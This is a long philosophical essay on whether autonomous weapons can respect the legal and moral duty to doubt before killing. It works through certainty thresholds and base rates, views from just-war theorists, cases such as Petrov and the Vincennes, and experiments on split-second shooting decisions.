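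### Why an accurate classifier can still be wrong about most of its targets

The threshold applies to *p*, which is not the same as the software's accuracy. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 20 of whom are combatants. A classifier flags 95% of combatants (its sensitivity) and passes over 95% of civilians (its specificity). It therefore flags 19 combatants and 49 of the 980 civilians. Only 19 of the 68 people it flags are combatants, so *p* for a flagged person is 28%.

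If a civilian's death counts as 20, attacking everyone flagged would mean a loss of 49 × 20 = 980, compared with 19 for sparing them all. To reach the 95% threshold, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one civilian in the whole town, which requires a specificity of about 99.9%.

The value of *p* depends on the base rate, the share of combatants among the people in view. If 900 of the 1,000 were combatants, as they might be along a trench line, the same software would flag 855 combatants and 5 civilians, and *p* would be over 99%. So the same weapon can pass the threshold in a trench and fail it badly in a town. Even a score that was well calibrated in testing will mislead if the test images contained a much larger share of combatants than the town does.

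A second check helps if it can fail in different ways from the first. If the classifier's errors were independent, a second pass over the 68 flagged people would leave about 18 combatants and 2.5 civilians, raising *p* to 88%, and a third pass would raise it above 99%. But software that has mistaken a farmer's hoe for a rifle will probably do so again from the same angle. If it repeated every error, *p* would stay at 28% after any number of passes. A different sensor, or a person who knows that farmers work that field in the morning, helps more than another pass.

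A human soldier with the same error rates, firing at everyone who looked like a combatant to him, would kill the same 49 civilians. According to an article on the legal website Just Security, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq from 2016 and 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead were simply close to a real target, but Khan and Gopal attributed many of the deaths to flawed or outdated intelligence that confused civilians with combatants. A force that underestimates its errors this badly can judge that a target meets a 95% threshold when the real probability that the target is a combatant is far lower.

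### When one knows that one doesn't know

Some philosophers would start from the doubt itself, without the numbers. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Alexander Guerrero (2007) describes Douglas, who wants pork for dinner and makes an honest effort to work out whether pigs have a moral status that would make it wrong to kill them for food. He can't decide, and kills the pig anyway because he likes the taste. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame, even if pigs turn out to have no such status. He argues more generally that someone who knows she doesn't know whether a living organism has significant moral status is to blame for killing it, or having it killed, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to.

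The principle does not apply directly to war, because enemy fighters have the same moral status as civilians, and the doubt is about whether a person is liable to attack. Guerrero mentions a related principle, "Don't Know, Don't Shoot", against firing into a place when one doesn't know whether anyone with moral status is there, though he doesn't defend it in detail. That principle could easily be extended to a soldier who knows that she doesn't know whether the man in front of her is a combatant.

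The main objection is that the principle is too demanding. Someone who is 95% sure that trees have no moral status still doesn't know it, and so would be to blame for using paper. Guerrero first replies with a weaker version that applies only to people who are less than, say, 80% confident. He concedes that this raises the question of where to draw the line, which the original version had seemed to avoid. He also defends the original, arguing that someone who is really unsure about trees and has an alternative ought to use it.

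In war the exception causes the opposite problem, because soldiers generally do believe that something of great moral significance compels them to kill, so the principle may forbid very little. Guerrero considers reading the exception in terms of expected value. On that reading, if there is an even chance that killing the pig does 100 points of harm, killing it would have to achieve more than 50 points of good. He rejects this, partly because people seldom have such precise probabilities and values, and asks instead whether the person believes she has a decisive moral reason to act. That test is closer to how people decide, but an engineer cannot design a weapon to apply it.

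Guerrero's account of the duty to investigate is more useful here. It holds that the more serious an act is, the more one must find out before doing it. A person about to demolish a house, for example, must check that nobody is inside. A commander who sends a drone into a town has a similar duty to find out roughly how many of the people there are civilians. The principle covers having something killed as well as killing it, so the commander cannot escape blame by leaving the last step to a machine.

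### A minimum that military advantage cannot lower

The last row of the table shows a worse problem with the formula. When the target, if he is a combatant, is about to kill many people, the threshold falls to 33%, so the formula permits an attack on a man who is twice as likely to be a civilian as a combatant.

In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Adil Haque (2012) criticizes this kind of reasoning, which he calls the "Balancing Approach" and attributes to leading states and scholars. Under this approach, the required certainty depends on the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. Haque argues that in many situations this would allow soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. He says the approach wrongly ignores the moral differences between killing people and letting them die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally.

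Under Haque's alternative, a soldier must at minimum not intentionally kill anyone whom she believes to be a civilian or does not reasonably believe to be a combatant, whatever the military gain. Above that minimum, the required certainty does vary with the harm that would result from wrongly attacking or wrongly holding fire, but killing still counts for more than letting die. If the target poses no immediate threat, as in most planned strikes on named individuals, she normally needs conclusive reason to believe that he is a combatant.

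He also requires soldiers to take whatever risk is necessary to become sure enough, and to hold their fire if they won't or can't. This is hard to reconcile with the British and French statements, which put the safety of troops first. Autonomous weapons could ease the conflict, since a machine can fly closer for a better view without endangering a soldier. A defender of delegation can fairly claim this as an advantage, provided that armed forces program the machine to fly closer when it needs a better view.

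Kimberly Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, objects that a standard based on belief creates conceptual and practical problems. She would replace it with the preponderance of the evidence, the standard many civil courts use, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. She also argues that Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die if he gives it further weight above the minimum. Even if this isn't double-counting, she thinks the difference deserves little weight where combatants have special duties to protect one another.

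Ferzan's standard has the advantage that someone other than the soldier can check it. It would be too permissive as a complete rule in a town, because a force that acted on bare preponderance could kill nearly as many civilians as combatants. It is still worth having as a minimum, because it rules out the attack at 33% and attacks on the people flagged in the town, at 28%.

### Whether a riskier killing is a worse one

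The formula also gives every civilian death the same weight. Noncombatant immunity, as Seth Lazar (2017) defines it, forbids intentionally killing noncombatants, whether the killer had good evidence or almost none. In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), Lazar argued that, other things being equal, killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent. Since civilians are more likely to be innocent than soldiers, this helps explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, even if some soldiers have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed.

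Suppose two drones each kill a farmer. The first drone's operators had put the probability that their target was a combatant at 96%, and the second drone's operators had put it at 28%. The formula assigns a loss of 20 to both deaths, but on Lazar's view the second killing is worse.

The obvious objection is that both farmers lost the same thing, their lives. The people who sent the drones were more reckless in one case than in the other, but that seems to affect how much to blame them, not how badly they treated the victim. A defender of Lazar could answer that people have a claim to reasonable care from anyone who might kill them, as well as a claim not to be killed, and that the second farmer was denied both. This is plausible, but it may mean that the second farmer suffered two wrongs without his killing being worse.

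The threshold is almost the same whoever is right. If *W* rises steadily from 20, when the target is certainly a combatant, to 40, when he is certainly a civilian, the threshold moves only from 95.2% to 95.4%, because the extra weight is small near the threshold. Lazar's principle makes much more difference to how gravely one should judge an attack far below the threshold.

### Wrongful killing as a price

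Many people will object to weighing deaths in this way at all. Suppose that a fleet of drones carries out 1,000 attacks, each with a 96% probability that the target is a combatant. On average, 40 civilians and 960 combatants die. If a civilian's death counts as a loss of 20 and a spared combatant as a loss of 1, the attacks bring a loss of 800, while holding fire would have brought a loss of 960. By the formula, the operation was justified. But the 40 civilians were not liable to attack, and each had a claim against being killed that killing 960 other people does not cancel.

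A defender of thresholds can reply that every soldier who fires under uncertainty also accepts some rate of error. A soldier who decides case by case, without naming a figure, may kill more civilians than a machine with a 96% threshold. When the figure is explicit, other people can argue that it is too low.

The reply justifies having a threshold, but not treating it as sufficient permission to attack. Passing 95% removes one reason not to attack. It doesn't show that the attack is necessary, that there was no time for another look, or that bystanders are safe, since *W* covers only the person targeted. Nor does it remove the need to examine the attack afterwards. If an army stops investigating a death because its overall error rate was within the limit, it has begun to treat the killing as an acceptable loss, as the objection describes.

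This is more serious when one program controls many drones. A soldier makes few such decisions in a lifetime, and different soldiers make different mistakes, but a single figure in a program can apply to every drone in a fleet. If that figure is too low, or if someone estimated *p* for a trench and then sent the drones to a town, the fleet will repeat the same mistake until somebody notices.

### Who applies the threshold and who chooses it

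Taken alone, Article 50(1) does not seem to require an agent who feels doubt. It requires a particular outcome in case of doubt, and a machine that does not fire whenever *p* is too low produces that outcome. Ferzan's standard also depends on the evidence, which a machine can weigh. Haque's minimum is harder for a machine to satisfy because it concerns what a soldier reasonably believes. But one could apply it to the commander, who would have to reasonably believe that the people the weapon will strike are combatants.

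Article 57 requires attackers to verify the target by every feasible means and to stop if the facts change. In practice they have to keep reassessing the target until impact, so it is not enough for a weapon to compute *p* at launch and apply a threshold once. The British statement creates a gap because it limits the duty to cancel to those with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. When a drone has no radio link, there may be no person with that possibility, and on a literal reading nobody would then have the duty. An army should not be able to escape this duty by buying a weapon that it cannot recall. The separate duty to take feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack is a good reason to use such a weapon only where little can change, or to require that it can reliably break off an attack by itself.

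So the rule requires factual doubt, at least in the functional sense of checking, waiting and reconsidering, and a machine could in principle do that. It does not require the machine to have moral doubt. But someone has to decide how much worse it is to kill a civilian than to let a combatant go, and no sensor can measure that. People make this choice before launch, and the intuition that doubt belongs in decisions to kill applies most strongly to it.

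Responsibility for the choice should depend on what each party can know and control. Engineers should be responsible for reporting error rates honestly, including those in smoke or among unfamiliar objects. They cannot set the threshold for every battlefield, because they don't know what will be at stake in a given attack. The state that fields the weapon should be responsible for the ratio of *W* to *M* and for a minimum that no commander may lower. A commander should be responsible for the estimate of who is in the area and for the decision to launch. If nobody deliberately chose the threshold and the weapon uses a default from a developer's tests, the state and the commander have still adopted the ratio it implies.

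## Whether human hesitation saves lives

Premise 3 is that human hesitation prevents wrongful or regrettable killing. Nobody can test this properly, because that would mean comparing the same battles with and without hesitation and counting the dead on every side, including people a hesitant soldier fails to protect. The evidence comes from single cases, disputed wartime records, and simulations that involve no real deaths.

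### The false alarm of 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet command centre that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. The computers reported one launch and then four more. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), he recalled that he "just sat there for a few seconds", staring at a red screen with the word "launch" on it. He then told his commander that the alarm was false. He was right, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

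Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that Petrov distrusted the satellite system and thought a real American attack would have been a barrage, not five missiles. Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, had not confirmed a launch, though it detects missiles only some time after they take off. Even so, he told TIME in 2015 that he had put the chances of a real attack at 50-50, while the satellites reported one "with the highest degree of certainty".

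Petrov's accounts differ on what kind of doubt he had. He told TIME that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war, which is a moral reason. But in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had no time to think about that and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. If so, his doubt was factual, and a program could have reached the same answer by a rule such as "wait for radar before reporting an attack". But somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand, and the designers believed they had already ruled out false alarms. Petrov could question the system because he knew things that nobody had put into its software, both about the system itself and about how a nuclear war would probably start.

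The case proves that a doubtful human can correct a machine that reports high confidence, but it doesn't establish how often this happens, and Petrov is famous because he turned out to be right. It is also uncertain whether he prevented a war. According to a Wikipedia text reposted on RallyPoint, a social network for the military, Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nuclear retaliation required confirmation from several sources. The mission had an interest in making the Soviet system sound safe, but if it was right, other people could still have caught the error. Humans also made the decision, only weeks before the Petrov incident, to shoot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

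### Soldiers who did not fire

Writers who want evidence beyond a single case often cite S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall claimed that only about 15% of the men in a typical infantry company fired their weapons in an action, and hardly ever more than a quarter. He thought that ordinary people have an inner resistance to killing, which many of them don't recognise until they have to kill. If he was right, armies have relied on the few soldiers who don't hesitate to kill.

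Marshall said that he had questioned about 400 companies of roughly 125 men each, or some 50,000 soldiers, soon after they had fought. Roger Spiller, a historian at the Army's staff college, searched Marshall's papers and found nothing to support this. According to History News Network, Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". John Westover, the aide who accompanied Marshall in Europe, did not remember him asking soldiers about it. Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in the war, called the claim "absurd, ridiculous and totally nonsensical". *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) added the recollections of a man who had attended Marshall's interviews in Korea, which did not support the figures either.

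The observation that some soldiers in combat don't fire still holds. American Heritage notes that a fair number of people had that impression before Marshall attached numbers to it. Nobody knows how large the share was, or why the men held back. Only some of those who didn't fire were unwilling to kill. A soldier in a foxhole may also see nobody to shoot at, be afraid of giving away his position, or be waiting for an order.

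Even if Marshall's numbers were sound, they would give premise 3 little support. The men his soldiers failed to shoot were enemy troops, so most were legitimate targets. Sparing a legitimate target may be admirable, but it does not prevent a wrongful killing, and the enemy soldier who survives may kill someone else. Hesitation supports the premise only if it is more common when the target is the wrong one.

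### What a fraction of a second changes

Psychologists can test this in a laboratory, because they know which targets should not be shot. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues showed students pictures of men holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a wallet or phone. The students had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" before a deadline. They lost 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. The rates below are averages of the published figures for Black and White targets.

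| Experiment | Time to respond | Unarmed men shot | Armed men not shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 850 milliseconds | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Second | 630 milliseconds | 14.2% | 9.9% |
| Third | 850 milliseconds | 2.5% | 3.1% |

When students had about a fifth of a second less to decide, they shot unarmed men at least twice as often and failed to shoot armed men more than three times as often. The extra time therefore made them better at telling armed men from unarmed men, not simply more reluctant to shoot. Haste also made the errors less fair. In the second experiment, students shot 16% of the unarmed Black men and 12% of the unarmed White men.

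The comparison is flawed because each experiment used different students, and those in the second played for more money and paid a larger penalty for answering late. In *Mental control and visual illusions*, Payne, Shimizu and Jacoby (2005) avoided these problems by asking the same people twice. Each of 33 students saw a face and then, for about a tenth of a second, a gun or a hand tool. They had half a second to say which it was, then answered again at their own pace without another look at the object. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their ability to tell guns from tools rose from 0.77 to 0.97, which works out to errors in about 11.5% of the hurried answers and 1.5% of the unhurried ones. The racial bias in the hurried answers disappeared when the students took their time.

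The students had usually seen the object correctly but pressed the wrong key. A second answer comes too late for someone who has already fired a gun, so the pause has to come before the shot. Payne and colleagues also warn that their objects were easy to recognise. In poor light, or when something hides part of the object, a person may misperceive it and remain confident however long she thinks.

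*How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) explains both results with a mathematical model. In the model, a person takes in evidence bit by bit and acts when the running total reaches one of two limits, "shoot" or "don't shoot". Under a tighter deadline people move the limits closer together, so they decide on less evidence and make more chance errors. A pause therefore helps while useful evidence is still coming in, but if the evidence is misleading, gathering more of it makes the wrong decision more likely.

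Students' performance in these tasks is a poor guide to how soldiers would perform. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, note that police officers usually do better than untrained civilians. But trained people also make many mistakes. According to *Examining cognition in action*, US Army infantry soldiers in a simulated drill shot when they should have held fire roughly 20–30% of the time. In *A Reasonable Officer*, 28% of participants in a realistic police scenario made at least one error with lethal force, most often by shooting a bystander who had suddenly pointed a phone. The odds of another error, shooting a man who was threatening only himself with a knife, rose by 12% with each additional year of police service.

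The best case for a deliberate delay comes from the criminologist Paul Taylor's *Engineering Resilience Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions*, a randomized experiment with 313 police officers. Each officer faced a man on a screen who, according to the dispatcher, might have a gun. The man suddenly pulled out either a gun or a phone. Remsberg reports in *Muzzle position can have major impact on shooting decisions* that nearly two-thirds of the officers who were already aiming shot the man with the phone, compared with 30% of those who began with the gun at navel level. Officers who began at navel level were 0.11 seconds slower on average, and every officer who faced a real gun still fired. Taylor cautions that the delay may not fully explain the difference, because a raised gun and arms can block an officer's view of the man's hands.

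Even a delay of a tenth of a second can get an officer killed. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground needed 360 milliseconds on average to raise it and fire. Officers who were already aiming at them needed 380 milliseconds to fire back. This is a real problem for premise 3, because the situations in which a pause would prevent the most mistakes are often those in which the person pausing is in the most danger.

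### Mistakes that time did not prevent

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and got no answer to its radio warnings. Sailors called out that the plane was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computer system correctly recorded it climbing. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain, Will Rogers, ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the plane.

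The crew of the *Vincennes* had far more time than Taylor's officers, and one of the crew's officers suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had judged it no threat. The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and made the information fit. Unlike in Petrov's case, the machine was right and the humans were wrong. A weapon that relied on the recorded altitude would at least have detected the climb, though it might still have misidentified the aircraft.

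In *We Shot the Wrong People*, former Ranger platoon leader Ray Ramos (2026) describes a smaller mistake, made with no sign of doubt. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

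Peirce thought that we inquire only when something unsettles us, and nothing unsettled Ramos, because everything he heard supported the same conclusion. His reports may also have been less independent than they seemed. The intercepts gave everyone a reason to expect the enemy, and the snipers and machine gunners then saw movement where they expected it. Telling Ramos to hesitate would have helped only if he had used the time to look for a different kind of evidence, such as the exact positions of his own men.

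Ramos thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants it to inform a human's decision, not replace it. He argues that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or in orderly airspace, but that in close ground combat a soldier has to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt, or planting a bomb. The *Vincennes* case partly supports his view, since the ship's sensors tracked the airliner correctly, but the airliner's flight into a naval battle suggests that airspace is less orderly than he assumes.

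His own mistake only weakly supports his position, because it shows that an experienced leader with elite troops can be confidently wrong, not that a machine would have done worse. His argument rests on the claim that software only matches patterns and cannot judge intentions, which may well be true of the object recognisers in today's drones. But his account also gives some reason to worry about how often soldiers judge a stranger's intentions correctly.

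### Fear, anger and killing without passion

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that fear and anger are a large part of why soldiers commit atrocities, and that engineers can build robots without either. He says a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, even if the enemy may destroy it first. He also cites the *Vincennes* as a case of people discarding information that contradicted what they expected, a failing he thinks a robot could avoid.

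Arkin's figures come from a survey that the US Army's medical service carried out among soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006:

- About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by kicking them or destroying their property when it wasn't necessary.
- Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.
- 17% agreed that they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.
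- 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating people as those with low levels.

This is strong evidence against an idealised picture of the conscientious soldier, but weaker evidence about killing, because the survey asked mainly about attitudes and lesser abuses. Anger may also partly reflect something else, such as heavy combat, that makes abuse more likely. Even if anger caused the whole difference, and a third of soldiers were very angry and mistreated people at twice the rate of the others, calming all the angry soldiers would reduce mistreatment by only a quarter.

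Experiments on fear give Arkin mixed support. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel threatened with an electric shock responded to targets sooner and with less confidence, but told friend from foe as well as before. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* cites a meta-analysis in which pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8% and made decision errors only slightly more likely. An electric shock is a mild threat compared with an ambush, so these results may understate the effects of fear in war.

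Arkin's point about self-protection is more convincing, and it fits the earlier result that a weapon that risks only itself should have to be more certain than a soldier. But the advantage depends on the army being willing to lose the machine.

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) attack the assumption that soldiers kill wrongly because of passion. They argue that many of the worst killings in history were cold and orderly. People in authority sorted human beings into categories, and others killed by category, as a job. In the Boer War, British forces swept the country in drives "organised like a sporting shoot" and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders judged progress by the body count, which gave soldiers a reason to count anyone in loose black clothing as an enemy.

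Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how people come to take part in the violence. When an authority approves it, people feel that the decision is no longer theirs. Routine keeps each person focused on the details of a task, which gives them fewer occasions to ask moral questions. When they see the victims as less than human, their usual restraints no longer seem to apply. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three effects, because operators defer to a system they barely understand, the work is divided into technical steps, and the target becomes a pattern in data. They add that uncertainty about a target gives someone a chance to object, and that automation removes this chance. They do not equate such weapons with genocide, and they accept that humans are no foolproof safeguard.

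Renic and Schwarz are right that removing anger does not rule out atrocities, since a murderous commander can still use an obedient machine. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that breaks programmed rules, but the organisation that writes those rules could itself want a high body count. Renic and Schwarz also cite a study which found that close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. A machine without anger would prevent few of those casualties unless it also identified people more accurately than soldiers do.

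Yet their history also counts against premise 3, because people who were able to hesitate carried out every one of these killings. A person was at the controls for each American drone strike, and Renic and Schwarz say the crews' targeting standards still deteriorated as strikes became routine. At most, they can claim that human reluctance makes mass killing harder to organise. They give some evidence for this when they note that the Nazis used new technology partly to avoid the horrors of killing face to face, which suggests that those horrors were hard on the killers. But German units had already shot more than a million people at close range.

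Which argument matters more depends on who owns the weapons. Panic, revenge and error are the main problems for an army that tries to obey the law, and Arkin's robot could reduce at least panic and revenge. But if an army intends to massacre civilians, its soldiers' reluctance may be one of the few remaining obstacles, even though it has often failed. Since nobody can sell autonomous weapons only to armies that try to obey the law, Renic and Schwarz have identified a serious drawback, though nobody has measured it.

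### Why several people can catch more than several copies

Even unreliable people can be useful if they make different mistakes. Suppose three people review every proposed attack, any of them can stop it, and each independently notices 20% of the mistaken ones. All three miss a mistaken attack 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time, so together they catch 49%. Three identical copies of a model that also notices 20% would together catch only 20%, because they receive the same data and miss the same mistakes.

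The figure of 49% assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, so that when one person misses a mistake, the others are no more likely to miss it. People's errors often aren't independent. In the second experiment by Correll and colleagues, more than 90% of the participants shot one particular unarmed man, so adding a second or third participant would seldom have saved him. Suppose that nobody can see half of all mistakes and that each person catches 40% of the rest. Each person still catches 20% of all mistakes, but three people together catch 39% instead of 49%.

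Shared information has a similar effect. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Taylor tested 306 officers on a scenario in which a man quickly drew a phone. According to Forensic's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, 62% of officers shot him when the dispatcher had said he appeared to be holding a gun, compared with 6% when the dispatcher had said he appeared to be talking on a phone. Three officers who hear the same false report provide a much weaker check than three who judge independently. The same is true of reviewers who see a machine's recommendation first and defer to it.

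It also matters who can stop the attack. If two of the three reviewers have to object, they catch only about 10% of mistakes, which is fewer than one person with a veto would catch. At least one person on the *Vincennes* and another on a nearby ship had doubts, but neither stopped the launch.

| Arrangement | Mistaken attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| One person, or three identical copies of a model | 20% |
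| Three independent people, any of whom can stop the attack | 49% |
| The same, but half of all mistakes are invisible to everyone | 39% |
| Three independent people, two of whom must object | 10% |

An independent check doesn't have to be a person, since engineers could also use models with different designs and training data. Petrov was a useful check on the satellites because he relied on knowledge they could not supply. A reviewer who sees only the machine's picture loses much of this advantage.

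Reviewers also stop justified attacks. In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 drone attacks are on civilians and 960 are on combatants, and a civilian's death counts as a loss of 20 and sparing a combatant as a loss of 1. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of the justified attacks, they save about 20 civilians and spare 137 combatants, a net gain of about 250. Three identical copies with the same error rates save 8 civilians and spare 48 combatants, a net gain of 112. But if the three people are merely hesitant, and each objects to 20% of all attacks, justified or not, they still save about 20 civilians but spare 468 combatants, and by this measure the review does more harm than good. On these figures, hesitation does more good than harm only if reviewers object more often to mistaken attacks than to justified ones.

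## Mercy and the freedom not to shoot

The calculations so far have counted every combatant who gets away as a loss. But soldiers sometimes hold their fire even when they are sure that the person in their sights is a legitimate target, and many people admire them for it. If this admiration is deserved, hesitation can be valuable even when it corrects no mistake, and a machine that never misidentified anyone would still lack something that a soldier has.

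### Walzer's naked soldiers

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, retells five cases from soldiers' letters and memoirs under the heading "Naked Soldiers":

- In 1917 the poet Wilfred Owen and his comrades saw a lone German running towards them with his head down and his arms stretched out, as if about to dive into the earth. Nobody offered to shoot because he looked too funny, and they soon took him prisoner.
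- Robert Graves, sniping in the same war, saw a German taking a bath about 700 yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the bather.
- George Orwell, in the Spanish Civil War, did not fire at a half-dressed man who ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers.
- Raleigh Trevelyan, at Anzio in the Second World War, told one of his men to scare off a German who had wandered into their line of fire, apparently enjoying the sunrise.
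- Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, was aiming at an Austrian officer when the man lit a cigarette, which made Lussu want one too. He knew it was his duty to fire, but he decided that killing a man on his own like that would be murder. His corporal also refused.

Walzer does not think any of these men had a right to be spared. Soldiers as a class train and carry arms to fight, so the enemy may attack them at any time, even in the bath, until a wound or capture takes them out of the war. Yet he thinks the refusals help to explain what a right to life is, because each soldier suddenly saw a fellow creature who was not threatening him. He calls the refusals acts of kindness, "more passionate than principled". He likens them to supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond duty, although a merciful soldier is doing less than he is permitted to do.

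Orwell's own account is less tidy than the extract in Walzer's book. In *Looking back on the Spanish war*, Orwell (1943) explains that he and another man had stayed out too long and were still in a ditch at dawn, with two hundred yards of almost bare ground behind them. He was a poor shot. He was also "thinking chiefly about getting back" to his trench while some aeroplanes distracted the enemy, which Walzer's quotation omits. The trousers were only part of the reason he didn't shoot, and he says the incident demonstrates "Nothing very much", since such things happen all the time in war.

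Mercy also made less difference in these cases than one might expect. Graves's bather died anyway, and Orwell would probably have missed. The other three men might well have died if someone else had been holding the rifle.

None of the five soldiers doubted that his target was an enemy. Lussu had moral doubt, because he asked himself whether he should kill the officer and reasoned his way to an answer. Orwell says only that "you don't feel like shooting" at such a man, which is hardly doubt. The cases are therefore better evidence for the value of being free to refuse than for the value of doubt.

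### The Argument from Human Agency

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, builds an objection to autonomous weapons on this freedom. He calls it the Argument from Human Agency, and had already devoted a chapter to human and artificial agency in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). It has three premises:

1. A soldier with an order to kill can still refuse when the moment comes.
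2. An autonomous weapon, once deployed, will carry out its programming, so nobody can revise the decision to kill.
3. When nobody can revise that decision, something of moral value is lost, even if the target is legitimate.

He concludes that anyone who wants to replace soldiers with such weapons needs a strong justification.

The second premise is consistent with the fact that engineers can program a drone to keep checking its target and break off if its confidence falls, because that drone stops when its estimate of the facts changes. Lussu changed his mind without learning anything that made the Austrian officer a less legitimate target. The premise does fail for a weapon that a person is watching and can call off in time, so the argument applies only to weapons that are fully out of the loop.

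One objection to the third premise is that combatants have no moral claim to be spared by their enemies, so it isn't obvious what is lost when a machine cannot spare them. Leveringhaus replies that rights are not all that matters morally. Killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, especially in war, where people often die because of where they are and which uniform they wear. This seems right, and it is also true outside war. For example, a landlord may have the right to evict a tenant the day after the rent is due, but it can still be better to wait a week.

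Another objection is that modern weapons had already removed most of this freedom. During NATO's air war over Kosovo, pilots flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs on a set of coordinates and never saw the people below. Leveringhaus answers that the pilot still had to decide whether to press the button, whereas an out-of-the-loop weapon removes human agency entirely once someone has deployed it. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may not be morally unique where a supervisor has almost no chance to override a weapon, but he would then say that many established weapons are worse than people assume.

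The button does not seem enough to separate the two cases, because somebody also has to launch an autonomous drone. Mercy depends more on what the person can see. Walzer's five soldiers could all see the man they might have killed, but a pilot at 15,000 feet could not, so very little mercy is lost if an autonomous drone replaces the bomber. The operator of a remotely piloted drone, however, may see a man holding up his trousers more clearly than Orwell did, so more would be lost by replacing that operator. Leveringhaus's argument is therefore stronger against some uses of autonomy than against others.

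### Weighing mercy against lives saved

The most difficult challenge for Leveringhaus is that autonomous weapons might save lives. He accepts that this could justify using them. No one owes it to a combatant to spare him, so losing the chance to do so violates no obligation and can be outweighed. His argument requires only that the humanitarian gains be high and that the weapons' defenders prove them.

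Heyns (2017), a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argues that full autonomy should be forbidden even if it could save many lives. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) starts from strong moral reasons to develop the weapons and puts the burden on opponents to outweigh them.

Leveringhaus doesn't say how large the gains would have to be, but an invented example gives some idea. Suppose that soldiers in a campaign would kill 60 civilians by mistake and machines would kill 40, and that either force would have the chance to kill 1,000 enemy combatants. The soldiers would spare 1% of those combatants out of mercy, and the machines would spare none. Using machines would then save 20 civilians but kill 10 combatants whom soldiers would have spared. Even if a combatant's life counts for as much as a civilian's, soldiers would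 have to spare more than 2% to do better than the machines. Nobody knows the real share, since Marshall's figures on soldiers who don't fire are worthless and, even if they were sound, wouldn't separate mercy from other reasons for not firing.

Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, points out that a spared combatant may go on to kill someone, a risk the example leaves out. During the Confederate evacuation of Richmond in the American Civil War, Ulysses Grant saw enemy troops crossing a bridge and did not have "the heart" to turn his artillery on them. He expected to capture them soon. Over the next week, those troops fought his men in some of the most desperate combat of the war, and Grant worried that they would escape and become guerrillas. Grant knew the wider situation and had the authority to put his own soldiers at risk. A private lacks both that knowledge and that authority, so Zając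 expects mercy by ordinary soldiers to do more harm than good on average, provided that their side's goals are good. If the goals are not good, he says, the soldiers should not be fighting at all.

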